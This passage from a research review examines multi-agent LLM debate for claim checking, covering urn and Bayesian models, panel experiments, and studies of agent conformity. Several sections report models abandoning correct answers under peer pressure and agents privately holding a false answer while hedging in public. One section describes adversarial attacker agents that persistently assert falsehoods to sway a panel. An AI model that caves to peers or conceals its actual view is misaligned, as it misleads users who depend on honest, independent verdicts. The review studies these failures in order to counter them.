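| 0 | 1/27 | 2/6 |
| 1 | 6/27 | 3/6 |
| 2 | 12/27 | 4/6 |
| 3 | 8/27 | 5/6 |

The average of the shares in the last column, weighted by their probabilities, is two-thirds, the same as the agents' starting share. This holds for any numbers. If an agent's urn has A balls, a share p of them correct, and the agent receives N answers from agents with the same beliefs, its expected new share is (Ap + Np)/(A + N), which equals p. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Some discussions move the agents towards the truth and others move them away from it, but these changes cancel out on average.

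Discussion can make the vote slightly less accurate. In this example, a vote on the first draws is right 74.1% of the time, but a vote on a second set of draws, after the urns have changed, is right 72.4% of the time. The agents are no more accurate individually, and their second draws all depend on the results of the first round.

The theorem requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears, including itself. This is true when the agents are identical and all hear each other. If the agents differ, individual beliefs may drift, but the group's combined belief still stays the same on average as long as all the agents hear each other and hold their beliefs equally firmly.

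Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. This is true of most of their benchmarks, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. Their record also seems to begin after the agents have read each other's answers once. Qwen's first recorded average on arithmetic was 54.0%, compared with 81.4% for an agent working alone. If the record does begin after that first exchange, the exchange lowered accuracy substantially, which the theorem doesn't explain.

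The urn model also leaves out the reasons agents give. When agents discuss Nigeria's urban population, a message pointing out that the 36% figure dates from 2008 adds one ball, the same as a message that gives only a verdict.

### A discussion in which reasons carry weight

An earlier theory gives reasons a role. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, assume that every answer comes from a "latent concept", which is roughly an interpretation of the question. An agent that reads its peers' messages updates its belief in each interpretation θ by Bayes' rule:

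P(θ | x, Z) ∝ P(θ) × P(x | θ) × Π P(zⱼ | θ)

Here x is the question, Z is the set of messages and zⱼ is one message. The last term multiplies the probabilities of all the messages under that interpretation, so a message has a large effect if it is much more likely under one interpretation than another.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether the Nigerian claim must be checked against current figures or whether any figure will do, and thinks the second, wrong interpretation is twice as likely. Two peers answer "refuted" without mentioning a date. If each message is twice as likely under the wrong interpretation, the odds against the right one rise to 8 to 1. A third peer then says that the 36% is from 2008 and that a newer document gives 52%. If that message is 20 times as likely under the right interpretation, the odds become 5 to 2 in its favour, so the third peer has persuaded the agent despite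 being outnumbered. If the third peer had said only "supported", and that message was twice as likely under the right interpretation, the odds would still be 4 to 1 against it.

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) use this framework to prove that the result of a discussion is more likely to be correct than a vote on the first answers. They assume that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the correct interpretation better than any other interpretation. They also assume that the correct interpretation leads to more correct answers, that every agent finds the question more probable under it than under any wrong one, that no agent has ruled it out, and that the agents' responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or strong shared biases could violate the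 independence assumption.

The two theories can both be true. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to symmetry: discussion is neutral when all agents update in the same way on the same kind of information, and can help when a correct, informative response breaks that symmetry. But the presence of a correct answer isn't enough. In the urn example, at least one of the three agents starts with the correct verdict 26 times out of 27, and the expected belief still doesn't rise. The theories differ because Hu and colleagues assume that agents give more weight to a response that fits the truth, whereas Choi and colleagues assume that agents count every answer equally.

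Correct responses may not have more influence than incorrect ones if the agents share a misconception. Estornell and Liu define a misconception as a wrong interpretation that a model treats as a better explanation of most questions of a certain kind than the right one. Such a misconception violates Hu and colleagues' assumption that agents assign the question a higher probability under the correct interpretation. Estornell and Liu prove that the more agents share a misconception, the less accurate the discussion becomes. They also prove that if enough responses point to the same interpretation, it determines the next answer regardless of the other responses and the question itself. In a group of identical agents, the favoured interpretation becomes less likely to change as the group grows.

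Hu and colleagues' experiments suggest that their conditions often don't hold. On six datasets, most of which test how well models judge answers, they compared discussion among seven copies of a model with a vote. Discussion did better in 15 of 22 comparisons, worse in six and the same in one, and most of the differences were smaller than the margin of error. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, discussion was ahead on all six datasets, by up to 4.1 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was 7.8 points behind on a set of reasoning problems. The outcome seems to depend on whether the model can recognise a good argument in the task it is given.

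### A panel of three GPT-5.5 agents

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested discussion for checking claims against evidence with a much newer model, GPT-5.5 Chat. The panel has a sceptic who looks for contradictions and gaps, an advocate who accepts paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert who checks that the evidence covers every part of the claim. All three read the same evidence and answer separately, then read each other's arguments and answer again. A fixed rule adopts any verdict shared by at least two agents. If no two agree, the sceptic can veto the claim. Otherwise the panel may abstain, which counts as an error.

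The test used 1,950 examples from six datasets, each with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Ji counted claims as unsupported if the evidence refuted them or was insufficient. RAGTruth and HaluEval contain language model output that may include made-up information. Each Composed example joins four WiCE claims and counts as supported only if all four are. The table compares the panel with a single agent, in percentages and percentage points, and gives recall separately for supported and unsupported claims.

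| Dataset | Single agent | Panel | Difference | Change in recall, supported | Change in recall, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 76.8 | 85.3 | +8.5 | +18.0 | −1.1 |
| Composed | 48.5 | 50.5 | +2.0 | +3.6 | +0.3 |
| RAGTruth | 63.8 | 65.8 | +2.0 | −6.7 | +10.7 |
| HaluEval | 82.4 | 82.9 | +0.5 | +2.4 | −1.3 |
| WiCE | 82.8 | 80.9 | −2.0 | −8.0 | +4.1 |
| SciFact | 81.3 | 76.9 | −4.4 | −7.1 | −1.7 |

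The differences don't measure the effect of discussion, because the single agent ran on a different model, GPT-5 mini. Ji calls this the study's largest limitation. The gain on VitaminC could come entirely from GPT-5.5 being a better model. On SciFact, discussion could have helped despite the loss, or done more harm than the loss suggests.

The results also depended on which single agent the panel was compared with. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single agent on three of the datasets, the panel went from 8.5 points ahead to 1.3 behind on VitaminC and from 2.0 ahead to 2.3 behind on RAGTruth. On WiCE it stayed slightly behind. These figures don't match the panel scores in the table, so something besides the single agent must have changed too. For example, the reasoning model scored 90.9% on VitaminC, so a panel at 85.3% would be 5.6 points behind it, not 1.3.

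Only the differences on VitaminC, Composed and SciFact are clearly larger than chance variation, and the panel still performed poorly on Composed. It recognised only 3.8% of the supported claims in that set and called nearly everything else unsupported. A program that always answered "unsupported" would score 50%, half a point less than the panel.

Ji interprets the recall figures as a shift in how strict the system is. On VitaminC, the panel accepted many supported claims that the single agent had rejected, with almost no loss on unsupported ones. On RAGTruth and WiCE, it was stricter than the single agent, which improved results on only one of the two datasets and worsened them on the other. A stricter panel will do better where the single agent is too lenient, even if the discussion brings no new insight. SciFact doesn't fit this pattern, because the panel did worse on both kinds of claim.

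### What changed between the rounds

The change of model doesn't affect Ji's comparisons of the panel's own rounds, speaking orders and prompts, because those results don't depend on the single agent.

The second round seldom added much. Ji converted the arguments to embeddings and measured how far each second-round argument was from everything said in the first round. The median distance was 0.068, where 0 means the same content, and 95% of arguments were below 0.347. This measure could miss a short but decisive point. Adding "in 2008" to an argument about the 36% figure would barely change its embedding, though it could change the verdict. Still, arguments with more new content were correct somewhat less often, perhaps because agents say more about difficult claims.

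One experiment suggests that reading earlier arguments helps. On WiCE, agents were right 83.6% of the time when they received the full discussion history and 78.8% when Ji hid it. This is better evidence about discussion than the main table because it compares the same model with and without earlier messages, though it covers only one dataset.

The order in which the agents spoke also affected the verdicts. When Ji ran every example in all six possible orders, accuracy varied by 1.6 to 4.0 points on five of the datasets and by 8.0 points on SciFact, from 73.2% to 81.2%. With the best order, the panel almost matched the single agent's 81.3% on SciFact. The first speaker tended to pull the others towards its role's preferred verdict, so panels rejected more claims when the sceptic began and accepted more when the advocate did. A vote among separate answers avoids this problem because it has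 no speaking order.

The agents' confidence was a poor guide to which of them was right. In the second round, confidence had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness, but 0.69 with the same agent's first-round confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those between 0.6 and 0.7. An agent that deferred to the most confident speaker would therefore gain little.

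Ji then tested whether better prompts would help, using a language model to write seven alternative sets of role prompts based on the panel's failures. On 120 test items, 20 from each dataset, the original prompts scored 53.3% and the best alternative 59.2%. The original score is about 20 points below the panel's average in the main experiment, so these items may have been unusually hard. The best alternative replaced seven abstentions with correct verdicts and lost none of the original correct answers. Because it was the best of seven, its gain could be due to chance, although it also gained 5.0 points on another 120 items.

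The panel got the other 49 items wrong under the original prompts and all seven alternatives, so no vote among the eight versions could have corrected them. In 40 of them, the panel rejected a supported claim. About ten of those 40 probably come from Composed, where the panel rejected nearly everything.

The three roles added little variety. Across all six datasets, the correlation between the advocate's errors and the domain expert's was 0.86. If all three agents' errors were that closely correlated, the formula at the start of this section implies that a vote would keep only about 14% of the gain from independent agents. The sceptic's errors were less correlated with the advocate's on WiCE (0.29) and SciFact (0.38). But the advocate and the expert nearly always failed together on those datasets, and two agreeing agents decide the verdict, so the sceptic could rarely correct them.

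### Different models and different first answers

Using different models is one way to make errors less similar. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback once on questions about cultural norms. Each model's accuracy after the exchange was higher than its accuracy alone in 19 of 21 settings, by an average of 7.05%. However, this result compares discussion with a single answer, not with a vote.

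Using different models doesn't guarantee an informative discussion. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven companies judged whether computer programs were correct. The panel's accuracy changed by less than a point after the models read each other's verdicts and reasons. The Tribunal study found that models from different companies can make similar errors on claims. The benefit of discussion depends on how the models' errors overlap, which an experimenter can measure before choosing the panel.

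Giving copies of one model different roles takes fewer resources but is less reliable. Choi and colleagues assigned personas such as doctor, psychologist and programmer to copies of Qwen2.5-7B. On 272 medical exam questions, discussion scored at most 84.2% and a vote scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions. On school mathematics, discussion scored at most 89.0% and a vote scored 93.7%.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers from one model and started the discussion with the five that differed most from one another. This raised the share of questions on which at least one agent began with the correct answer from 79.2% to 91.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74.2% to 90.3% with Llama-3.1-8B. With these starting answers, discussion beat a vote in 11 of 16 comparisons across the two models, usually by a few points or less. In ordinary discussions,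 however, the variety of first answers barely predicted how much the discussion would help, with correlations of 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

In claim checking, it is easy to make agents' verdicts vary. There are only three or four possible verdicts, so a system could assign one to each agent and the correct verdict would always be present. DebateCV nearly does this by assigning one debater to each side, but its untrained judge still did worse than a single agent. Agents need different reasons or readings of the evidence, and a way to tell which is right.

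Confidence could serve that purpose if it were more reliable than in Ji's panel. Zhu and colleagues extended the urn model to give more weight to more confident answers. They proved that the expected belief in the correct answer then rises each round, provided that confident answers are more often right. They also trained the agents to state their confidence accurately and to take their peers' confidence into account. These agents beat a vote in 15 of 16 comparisons, though the extra training may account for some of the gain.

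### Asking agents to check a disagreement

A panel can also find out who is right by checking the point on which its members differ. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, work out how much there is to gain. They divide questions into those the vote gets right (a share V), those where someone has the correct answer but is outvoted (H, the "recoverable headroom"), and those where nobody has it (N). The gain from discussion is

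G = H·R + N·I − V·L

R is the share of outvoted correct answers that the discussion recovers, I is the share of questions nobody got right at first that it solves, and L is the share of correct vote results that it changes to wrong ones. Suppose a vote is right on 80 of 100 claims, one agent is right but outvoted on eight, and nobody is right on 12. If the discussion recovers four of the eight, solves one of the 12 and gets four of the 80 wrong, the net gain is one correct verdict. Copies of GPT-4o that nearly always agree leave few outvoted correct answers to recover, so even a low L could cancel the benefit.

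Zhao and colleagues model checking as adding balls to the urn. If two of three agents say "refuted", one correctly says "supported", and the agents had no initial preference, the correct verdict is one ball behind. To overturn the majority, a check has to add over one more ball for the correct verdict than for the wrong one. Checking can also weaken the agents' belief in the correct verdict, for example if that verdict already has 80% of the balls but gets only 75% of the new ones. To avoid this, a check has to be more reliable on claims where the agents are already likely to be right.

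In experiments with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary discussion among four agents averaged 74.8% on eight sets of exam and reasoning questions, while a vote among 20 answers averaged 71.6%. Most of that lead came from 60 questions on moral judgement, where discussion scored 50% and the vote scored 30%. On the other seven sets, discussion led by an average of only 0.8 points. Qwen2.5-3B, an older and slightly smaller model, gained almost nothing from discussion, so the neutral effect that Choi and colleagues describe may be less common in newer models.

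The prompt affects whether agents check anything. Choi and colleagues told theirs to use the other opinions "carefully as additional advice", which encourages agents to count opinions. Chen and colleagues gave their cooperative debaters more specific instructions, to look for decisive errors on either side and propose tests that would reverse the result if they failed. These debaters did better than opposing ones, but the researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much the wording contributed.

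For the Nigerian claim, such a prompt might ask which year the 36% figure describes and whether any passage gives a later figure. An agent could answer from the documents without considering how many peers had said "refuted". An experimenter could test whether this kind of prompt helps by using only claims on which the first verdicts differ, giving half the panels a question about the disputed fact and the other half a general request to reconsider. But if every agent overlooks the date, the panel will have no disagreement about it to check.

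## How agents give way to the group

A panel can check a disagreement only if its agents still disagree after the discussion. If the one agent that noticed the date on the Nigerian figure switches to "refuted" just because its two peers said so, the final verdicts will be unanimous and nobody will know to check the date.

The main experiments on such switches use exam questions, trivia and, in one case, computer programs, and none tests claim checking. The nearest result from claim checking comes from Ji's GPT-5.5 panel, where the first speaker influenced the other agents. Agents that have the evidence might be harder to sway because they could check the disputed point, but they might also misread the evidence again.

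### Asch's experiment with language models

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length. Each participant sat in a group whose other members were secretly working with Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. The right answer was easy to see, yet many participants went along with the group at least once.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted this design for language models. Their test, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions that mostly require reasoning. A model answers each question alone and then, in a separate run, as the last of seven agents. The researchers wrote the other six agents' lines into the prompt.

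In the "wrong guidance" condition, all six give the same wrong answer. In the "trust" condition, they answer five earlier questions correctly before giving a wrong answer to the current one. The "doubt" condition reverses this, with five wrong answers followed by a correct one. The conformity rate is the share of questions the model got right alone but wrong in the group:

CR = (right alone and wrong in the group) / (right alone)

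| Model | Wrong guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

In the doubt column, the six peers are right about the current question, so a model that gets it wrong has gone against the group instead of conforming in the usual sense. These figures show that a model can learn to distrust peers with a bad record, and can distrust them so much that it drops an answer it would have given alone.

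The other two columns probably overstate conformity, because BenchForm has no re-ask baseline to show which answers would have changed anyway. BenchForm also doesn't have the model commit to an answer before the others speak, whereas an ordinary debate does.

Peers also corrected models' mistakes. When all six peers gave the correct answer, Qwen2-72B corrected 56.1% of the answers it had got wrong alone, about twice the share of correct answers it lost when its peers were wrong. Llama3-70B corrected 35.9% of its wrong answers and lost 14.7% of its correct ones. However, *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that wrong peers misled models more effectively than correct peers put them right. The balance evidently depends on the models and the questions.

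Asch-style studies of people found that a single dissenter greatly reduces the pressure to conform. Llama3-70B showed the same pattern. Its error rate in the doubt condition fell from 69.9% to 32.6% as the number of peers giving the same answer went from six to three, with a particularly large drop after the first dissenter. But one dissenter raised Qwen2-72B's conformity rate from about 30% to 40%.

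### Separating conformity from second thoughts

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) added the missing baseline in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, without seeing each other's answers. They disagreed on 1,048 questions, of which 1,040 had complete records, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs.

Each agent then answered again in three separate runs, each starting from its first answer. In one it only reflected on that answer, in another it saw the other four agents' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning. Hao and colleagues called a switch "strict conformity" if the agent kept its answer on reflection but adopted another agent's after seeing the others' answers without their reasoning.

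| What the agent did | Pairs | Share | Harmful | Corrective | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched on reflection alone | 1,923 | 37.0% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 18.5% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after seeing reasoning | 487 | 9.4% | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% | | | |
| Never switched | 1,687 | 32.4% | | | |

A before-and-after comparison would have greatly overstated the peers' influence. When agents saw only their peers' answers, 2,436 switched, but 1,342 of those had also switched after reflection alone.

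Even the 960 cases of strict conformity may include some chance switches, because an agent that wavers between two answers can keep its answer in the reflection run by luck and change it in the next. Seeing the peers' answers raised the overall switching rate by 9.9 percentage points, from 37.0% to 46.9%, which is less than the 18.5% in the table. Peers who agreed with an agent may also have stopped it from switching, so the true share could lie between 9.9% and 18.5%. A second reflection run would help settle this.

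The baseline depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. On another set of exam questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when prompted only to answer again and 16.7% when prompted to reconsider. On MMLU-Pro, reflection alone changed 11.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74.1% of Qwen3-Plus's. A fact-checker would therefore need to measure the baseline for its own model and prompt.

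Conformity corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled. Of the 1,811 agents that started with a wrong answer and kept it on reflection, 891 had no peer with a correct answer to adopt. Of the other 920, 349 (38%) adopted the correct answer. Of the 1,466 agents that started with a correct answer and kept it on reflection, 295 (20%) later gave it up. After Hao and colleagues adjusted for the number of peers that shared an agent's first answer, which may have been higher for correct answers, corrections were still 8.75 percentage points more likely than harmful switches.

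Agents were right far more often when more of their peers were correct. Hao and colleagues constructed groups of four peers in which none, one, two or three gave the correct answer, and agents were then right 5.6%, 14.0%, 61.2% and 89.2% of the time. A single correct peer, like the agent that noticed the date on the Nigerian figure, therefore made little difference against three wrong ones.

Reasons didn't make switching safer, since harmful switches slightly outnumbered corrective ones among agents that switched only after seeing reasoning. Hao and colleagues also tested the effect of a single peer on questions where GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the peer's wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave no reason, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but wrong argument. The argument also raised the rate from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to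 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. An agent that responds only to arguments avoids conformity but can still reach the wrong verdict.

Discussion didn't improve the group's decision. On the disputed questions, individual agents were right 42.2% of the time after reflection and 45.9% after reading their peers' reasoning. But across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both cases. Compared with reflection, full discussion changed the vote from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107. It also used 57% more tokens.

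### When harmful switches outnumber corrections

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, discuss common-sense questions, a general-knowledge exam and school mathematics over two rounds. More agents switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one than the other way round, and these harmful switches became more common in the second round.

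Discussion was less accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers in 21 of 30 combinations of group and dataset, including all ten on common-sense questions. The largest loss was on the exam, where the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Groups of three GPT-4o-mini agents changed by less than a point on every dataset. Each score came from five runs of 100 questions, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

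Part of the contrast with Hao and colleagues' results comes from the choice of questions. They used only disputed questions, and GPT-4o initially answered 36.9% of these correctly. Discussion improves on that accuracy if the share of wrong answers the agent corrects is more than about 0.6 times the share of correct answers it abandons. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini solved 93.2% of the school mathematics problems, so for discussion to help, the first share would have to be more than about 14 times the second.

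Wynn and colleagues also found that agents were most likely to drop a correct answer when no peer shared it. Conformity would produce this pattern, but so could hard questions, because agents are more likely to disagree on them and are less sure of their own answers. The study didn't ask agents the same questions again without showing them their peers' answers, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

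### One round removes nearly all disagreement

Losing disagreement can be harmful even if accuracy stays the same. In Shu's study, seven models judged computer programs, first separately and then over three rounds of discussion. The figures below cover the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round.

| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Votes split 4–3 | Majority correct |
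|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 39.5% | 10 | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 92.4% |

Before discussion, the panel was wrong on 24 programs, and its vote was split on 16 of them, so split votes flagged two-thirds of its errors. After three rounds of discussion, it was wrong on 22, and all of those verdicts were unanimous. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug changed its verdict because "the majority of reviewers" thought the program was correct.

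Shu then tested whether an outside check could still help. The check ran each program on a fifth of its tests, and its result replaced one judge's vote. With seven voters, changing one vote can alter the outcome only if the split is 4–3. Shu replaced each judge in turn, making 2,037 substitutions per round. Eight substitutions changed the panel's decision before the discussion, all for the better, but none did after any round of discussion.

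Those eight substitutions involved only two programs, so the practical loss was small. A check able to overrule the whole panel could still have corrected unanimous errors. But checks take a lot of resources in most settings, and after the discussion the votes no longer showed which verdicts to check.

The 291 remaining programs were easier than the original 600, because Shu had to drop programs with unreadable answers, which some judges tended to give on disputed programs. In the first round, the judges split 4–3 on 31.1% of the dropped programs, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The results therefore provide little evidence about the most contested cases.

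Shu also varied what the judges saw before they answered again. On 280 programs with complete results, they were unanimous on 43% at the start and on these shares afterwards:

| What the judges saw | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78% |
| Only an instruction to take a second careful look | 84% |
| Their peers' real verdicts | 90% |
| Their peers' real verdicts and reasoning | 94% |

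Most of the convergence therefore happened without any peers, and showing judges their peers' reasoning added little to showing them the verdicts alone. But the verdicts did affect which way the judges moved. When the verdicts were random, 89.5% of switches went towards the majority verdict. A system that asks each agent to reconsider could lose much of the disagreement that would have revealed its errors, even if the agents never discuss the claim.

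Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found a similar effect in debates among three copies of the same small open model. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B in turn on questions about knowledge, morality and safety. Debate beat a vote on the first answers by 0.5 to 1.2 points. However, the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate than after the same number of rounds of separate reflection.

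They expressed the loss of independence as a number of effective voters:

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. If the agents are right and wrong independently, ρ is 0 and n is 3. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and n is 1. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, so agreement among the three agents was hardly better evidence than one agent's opinion. Twelve rounds of reflection left 1.70 to 2.10.

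### What changes inside the agent

Asking an agent why it switched answers isn't a reliable way to find out. When Weng and colleagues questioned models that had changed their answers in BenchForm, Llama3-70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260, so researchers have tried to study the process more directly.

Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers and made each one choose an answer right after reading its peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, this early choice matched the agent's eventual new answer in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% when agents changed their answers after reflection alone. The other two models showed smaller gaps of 17 and 36 points. Much of the reasoning in a debate transcript may therefore justify a choice the agent had already made.

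An agent may choose early because it is conforming or because a good argument convinces it as it reads. To compare the two influences, Batra and colleagues showed Qwen either the peers' final answers or their reasoning with the final answer line removed. The reasoning had about twice as much effect as the answers. However, an argument usually reveals its conclusion, so some of that effect may have come from knowing the peers' answers.

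In an ordinary debate, an agent's prompt contains its own last response and its peers' responses, each labelled by author. In another experiment, Batra and colleagues swapped the text of the agent's response with that of a peer who disagreed, so that the peer's argument appeared to be the agent's own. They also moved the agent's labelled response elsewhere in the prompt to test whether position alone made a difference.

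Labelling a text as the agent's own multiplied the odds that the agent would choose that text's answer by about 2.1 in Qwen, 3.0 in Llama and 3.7 in Gemma. Moving the text changed the odds by about 3% at most. The agents evidently gave weight to authorship as well as content. Labels about a peer's identity or expertise can also have an effect. A preference for its own text can keep an agent from conforming, even when its answer is wrong.

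### Represented but not stated

An agent that gives way may still hold information that points to its original answer. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for such information in four open models. They used questions that require an intermediate fact, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. After the model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome".

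Ni and Zou then examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, just before it answered again. The Jacobian lens converts these numbers into a ranking of the words the model is disposed to produce. They measured how often the intermediate fact ("Spain") ranked in the top 100, and subtracted how often an unrelated control, such as another country, did. They did this both with the model's first answer visible in the prompt and with it hidden. The last two columns cover only models that gave in.

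| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Original fact above control, visible | Original fact above control, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 85 points | 43 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 22 points | 29 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 24 points | 37 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 3 points | 25 points |

After giving in, every model still represented the original fact when its first answer was hidden. In the two Qwen models, the fact could also affect the answer. When Ni and Zou strengthened the activations for the original fact, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of trials with the smaller Qwen model and 19% with the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened those for an unrelated fact. The intervention had no such effect in Gemma or Llama.

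The hidden-answer columns also show that an agent's resistance to pressure can depend on whether it sees its first answer. Qwen3.5-4B seemed very resistant when it could see that answer, but gave in on nearly nine out of ten questions when it couldn't. Llama gave in less often when its first answer was hidden. BenchForm never shows a model its earlier answer, so its conformity rates may not apply to debates where agents can see theirs.

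These measurements don't establish that an agent secretly believes its original answer, because the question mentions the Sagrada Familia and a model may work out "Spain" from it again whatever answer it then gives. A low reading doesn't prove that an agent was persuaded, either. When a coordinator told the agents which answer to state regardless of their beliefs, the reading fell to 4 points or less in three of the four models, though the agents had been given no reason to change their minds.

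An earlier attempt by Ni and Zou failed for a related reason. They tried to read the agent's original multiple-choice letter from its activations at the point where it answered. They tested the method on agents they had told to report a different letter, so they knew the correct result. The method ranked the original letter first in none of 1,000 cases.

### Believed but not said

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can privately accept a false answer without saying so to the group. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them were attackers that kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked every ordinary agent the question in a separate call that the others couldn't see, and compared its reply with what it had said in the group.

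Without an attacker, an average of 0.6% of ordinary agents privately gave the false answer at the end, across six models and three sets of questions. The average rose to 44.8% with one attacker and 60.5% with three. With three attackers, ordinary agents privately gave the false answer after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7% of turns. Agents that privately gave the false answer mostly ignored the claim or hedged when they spoke.

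The private question asked for an answer based on the agent's knowledge and the discussion, so some agents might just have been reporting what the group had said. When Huang and colleagues explicitly asked the agents for their own view, 86.4% of the false answers stayed the same. Agents that privately held the true answer rejected the false one in 61.9% of their turns, so the true answer was easier to detect in the discussion than the false one. This counts against another explanation, that people and models don't always state an answer in open conversation.

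Earlier studies that compared public and private answers mostly found that agents agreed in public but kept their own view in private. Huang and colleagues' results may differ because their attackers were a persistent minority, whereas most of the earlier studies used a majority, as Asch's did. Research on people has found that minorities tend to change private judgements more than public ones. However, the false answer gained supporters as it spread. An agent's chance of adopting it in a given round rose from 9% when no other ordinary agent held it to 66% when at least five did.

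The results don't necessarily conflict with Ni and Zou's, because the two teams measured different things. An agent could represent "Spain" internally and still answer "Rome" in private. Each private answer also comes from a new call to the model with the recent discussion in its prompt, so it doesn't directly show what the agent believes. For someone running a panel, the private answer is still more useful, because it shows how the agents would vote in a secret ballot. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a secret ballot after the discussion would have revealed more false answers than the transcript did, but it wouldn't have recovered the true ones.

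Models could give up correct answers they had known before the discussion. On one set of questions, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85% of the answers beforehand. With three attackers, HY3 ended with the false answer on 25% of the facts it had known, and GPT-OSS-120B on 80%. The two would have seemed equally good choices for a panel if judged only on their accuracy when answering alone.

### Prompts that encourage independence

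The simplest remedy is to tell agents to think for themselves. Weng and colleagues tried this in BenchForm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. They took the questions each model had answered correctly alone and measured the share it also answered correctly in both the trust and doubt conditions. With the new prompt, Llama3-70B's share rose from 28.6% to 40.0%, and Qwen2-72B's from 57.6% to 68.6%.

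Asking models to double-check their answers worked even better for Llama3-70B, raising the share to 68.5%. With Qwen2-72B it made almost no difference overall, but the conformity rate in the trust condition rose from 30.5% to 45.0%. In Wynn and colleagues' study, telling agents they would receive a payoff for correct answers didn't reliably reduce harmful switches, and in many cases increased them.

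A prompt that makes agents less likely to change their answers can also prevent corrections. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and gave the top 20% a prompt that encouraged independence. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and corrective ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. When they used the answer key, which a real fact-checker wouldn't have, to select agents that were correct but likely to give way, the same kind of prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points.

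### Recording verdicts and protecting a correct minority

A panel can record its initial disagreement by saving every verdict before any discussion or second look. This adds almost no work, because the agents have to give a first verdict anyway. In Shu's full set of 600 programs, the majority was right on 65.3% of those with a 4–3 split and 85.5% of the others. Fact-checkers could use the recorded verdicts to identify disputed claims and send them for another search or to a human editor.

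Shu also tried using the program tests to overrule the panel only when the vote was 4–3. Before the discussion, this raised accuracy by 0.69 points, or two programs out of 291. By the second round, no 4–3 votes were left. Using the tests to overrule any verdict after the discussion lowered accuracy by 0.34 points, or one program. These differences are too small to show how much a fact-checker would gain, and claims don't come with tests to run. The record also can't reveal an error that every agent made from the start.

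*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from DebateCV's) tried to recover correct minority answers after the discussion. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 discussed 1,754 questions from six general benchmarks and ended up split two to one on 686 of them. The lone agent was right in 175 of these cases. The majority was right on 74.3% of all questions, so siding with the lone agent in exactly those 175 cases would have raised accuracy to 84.3%.

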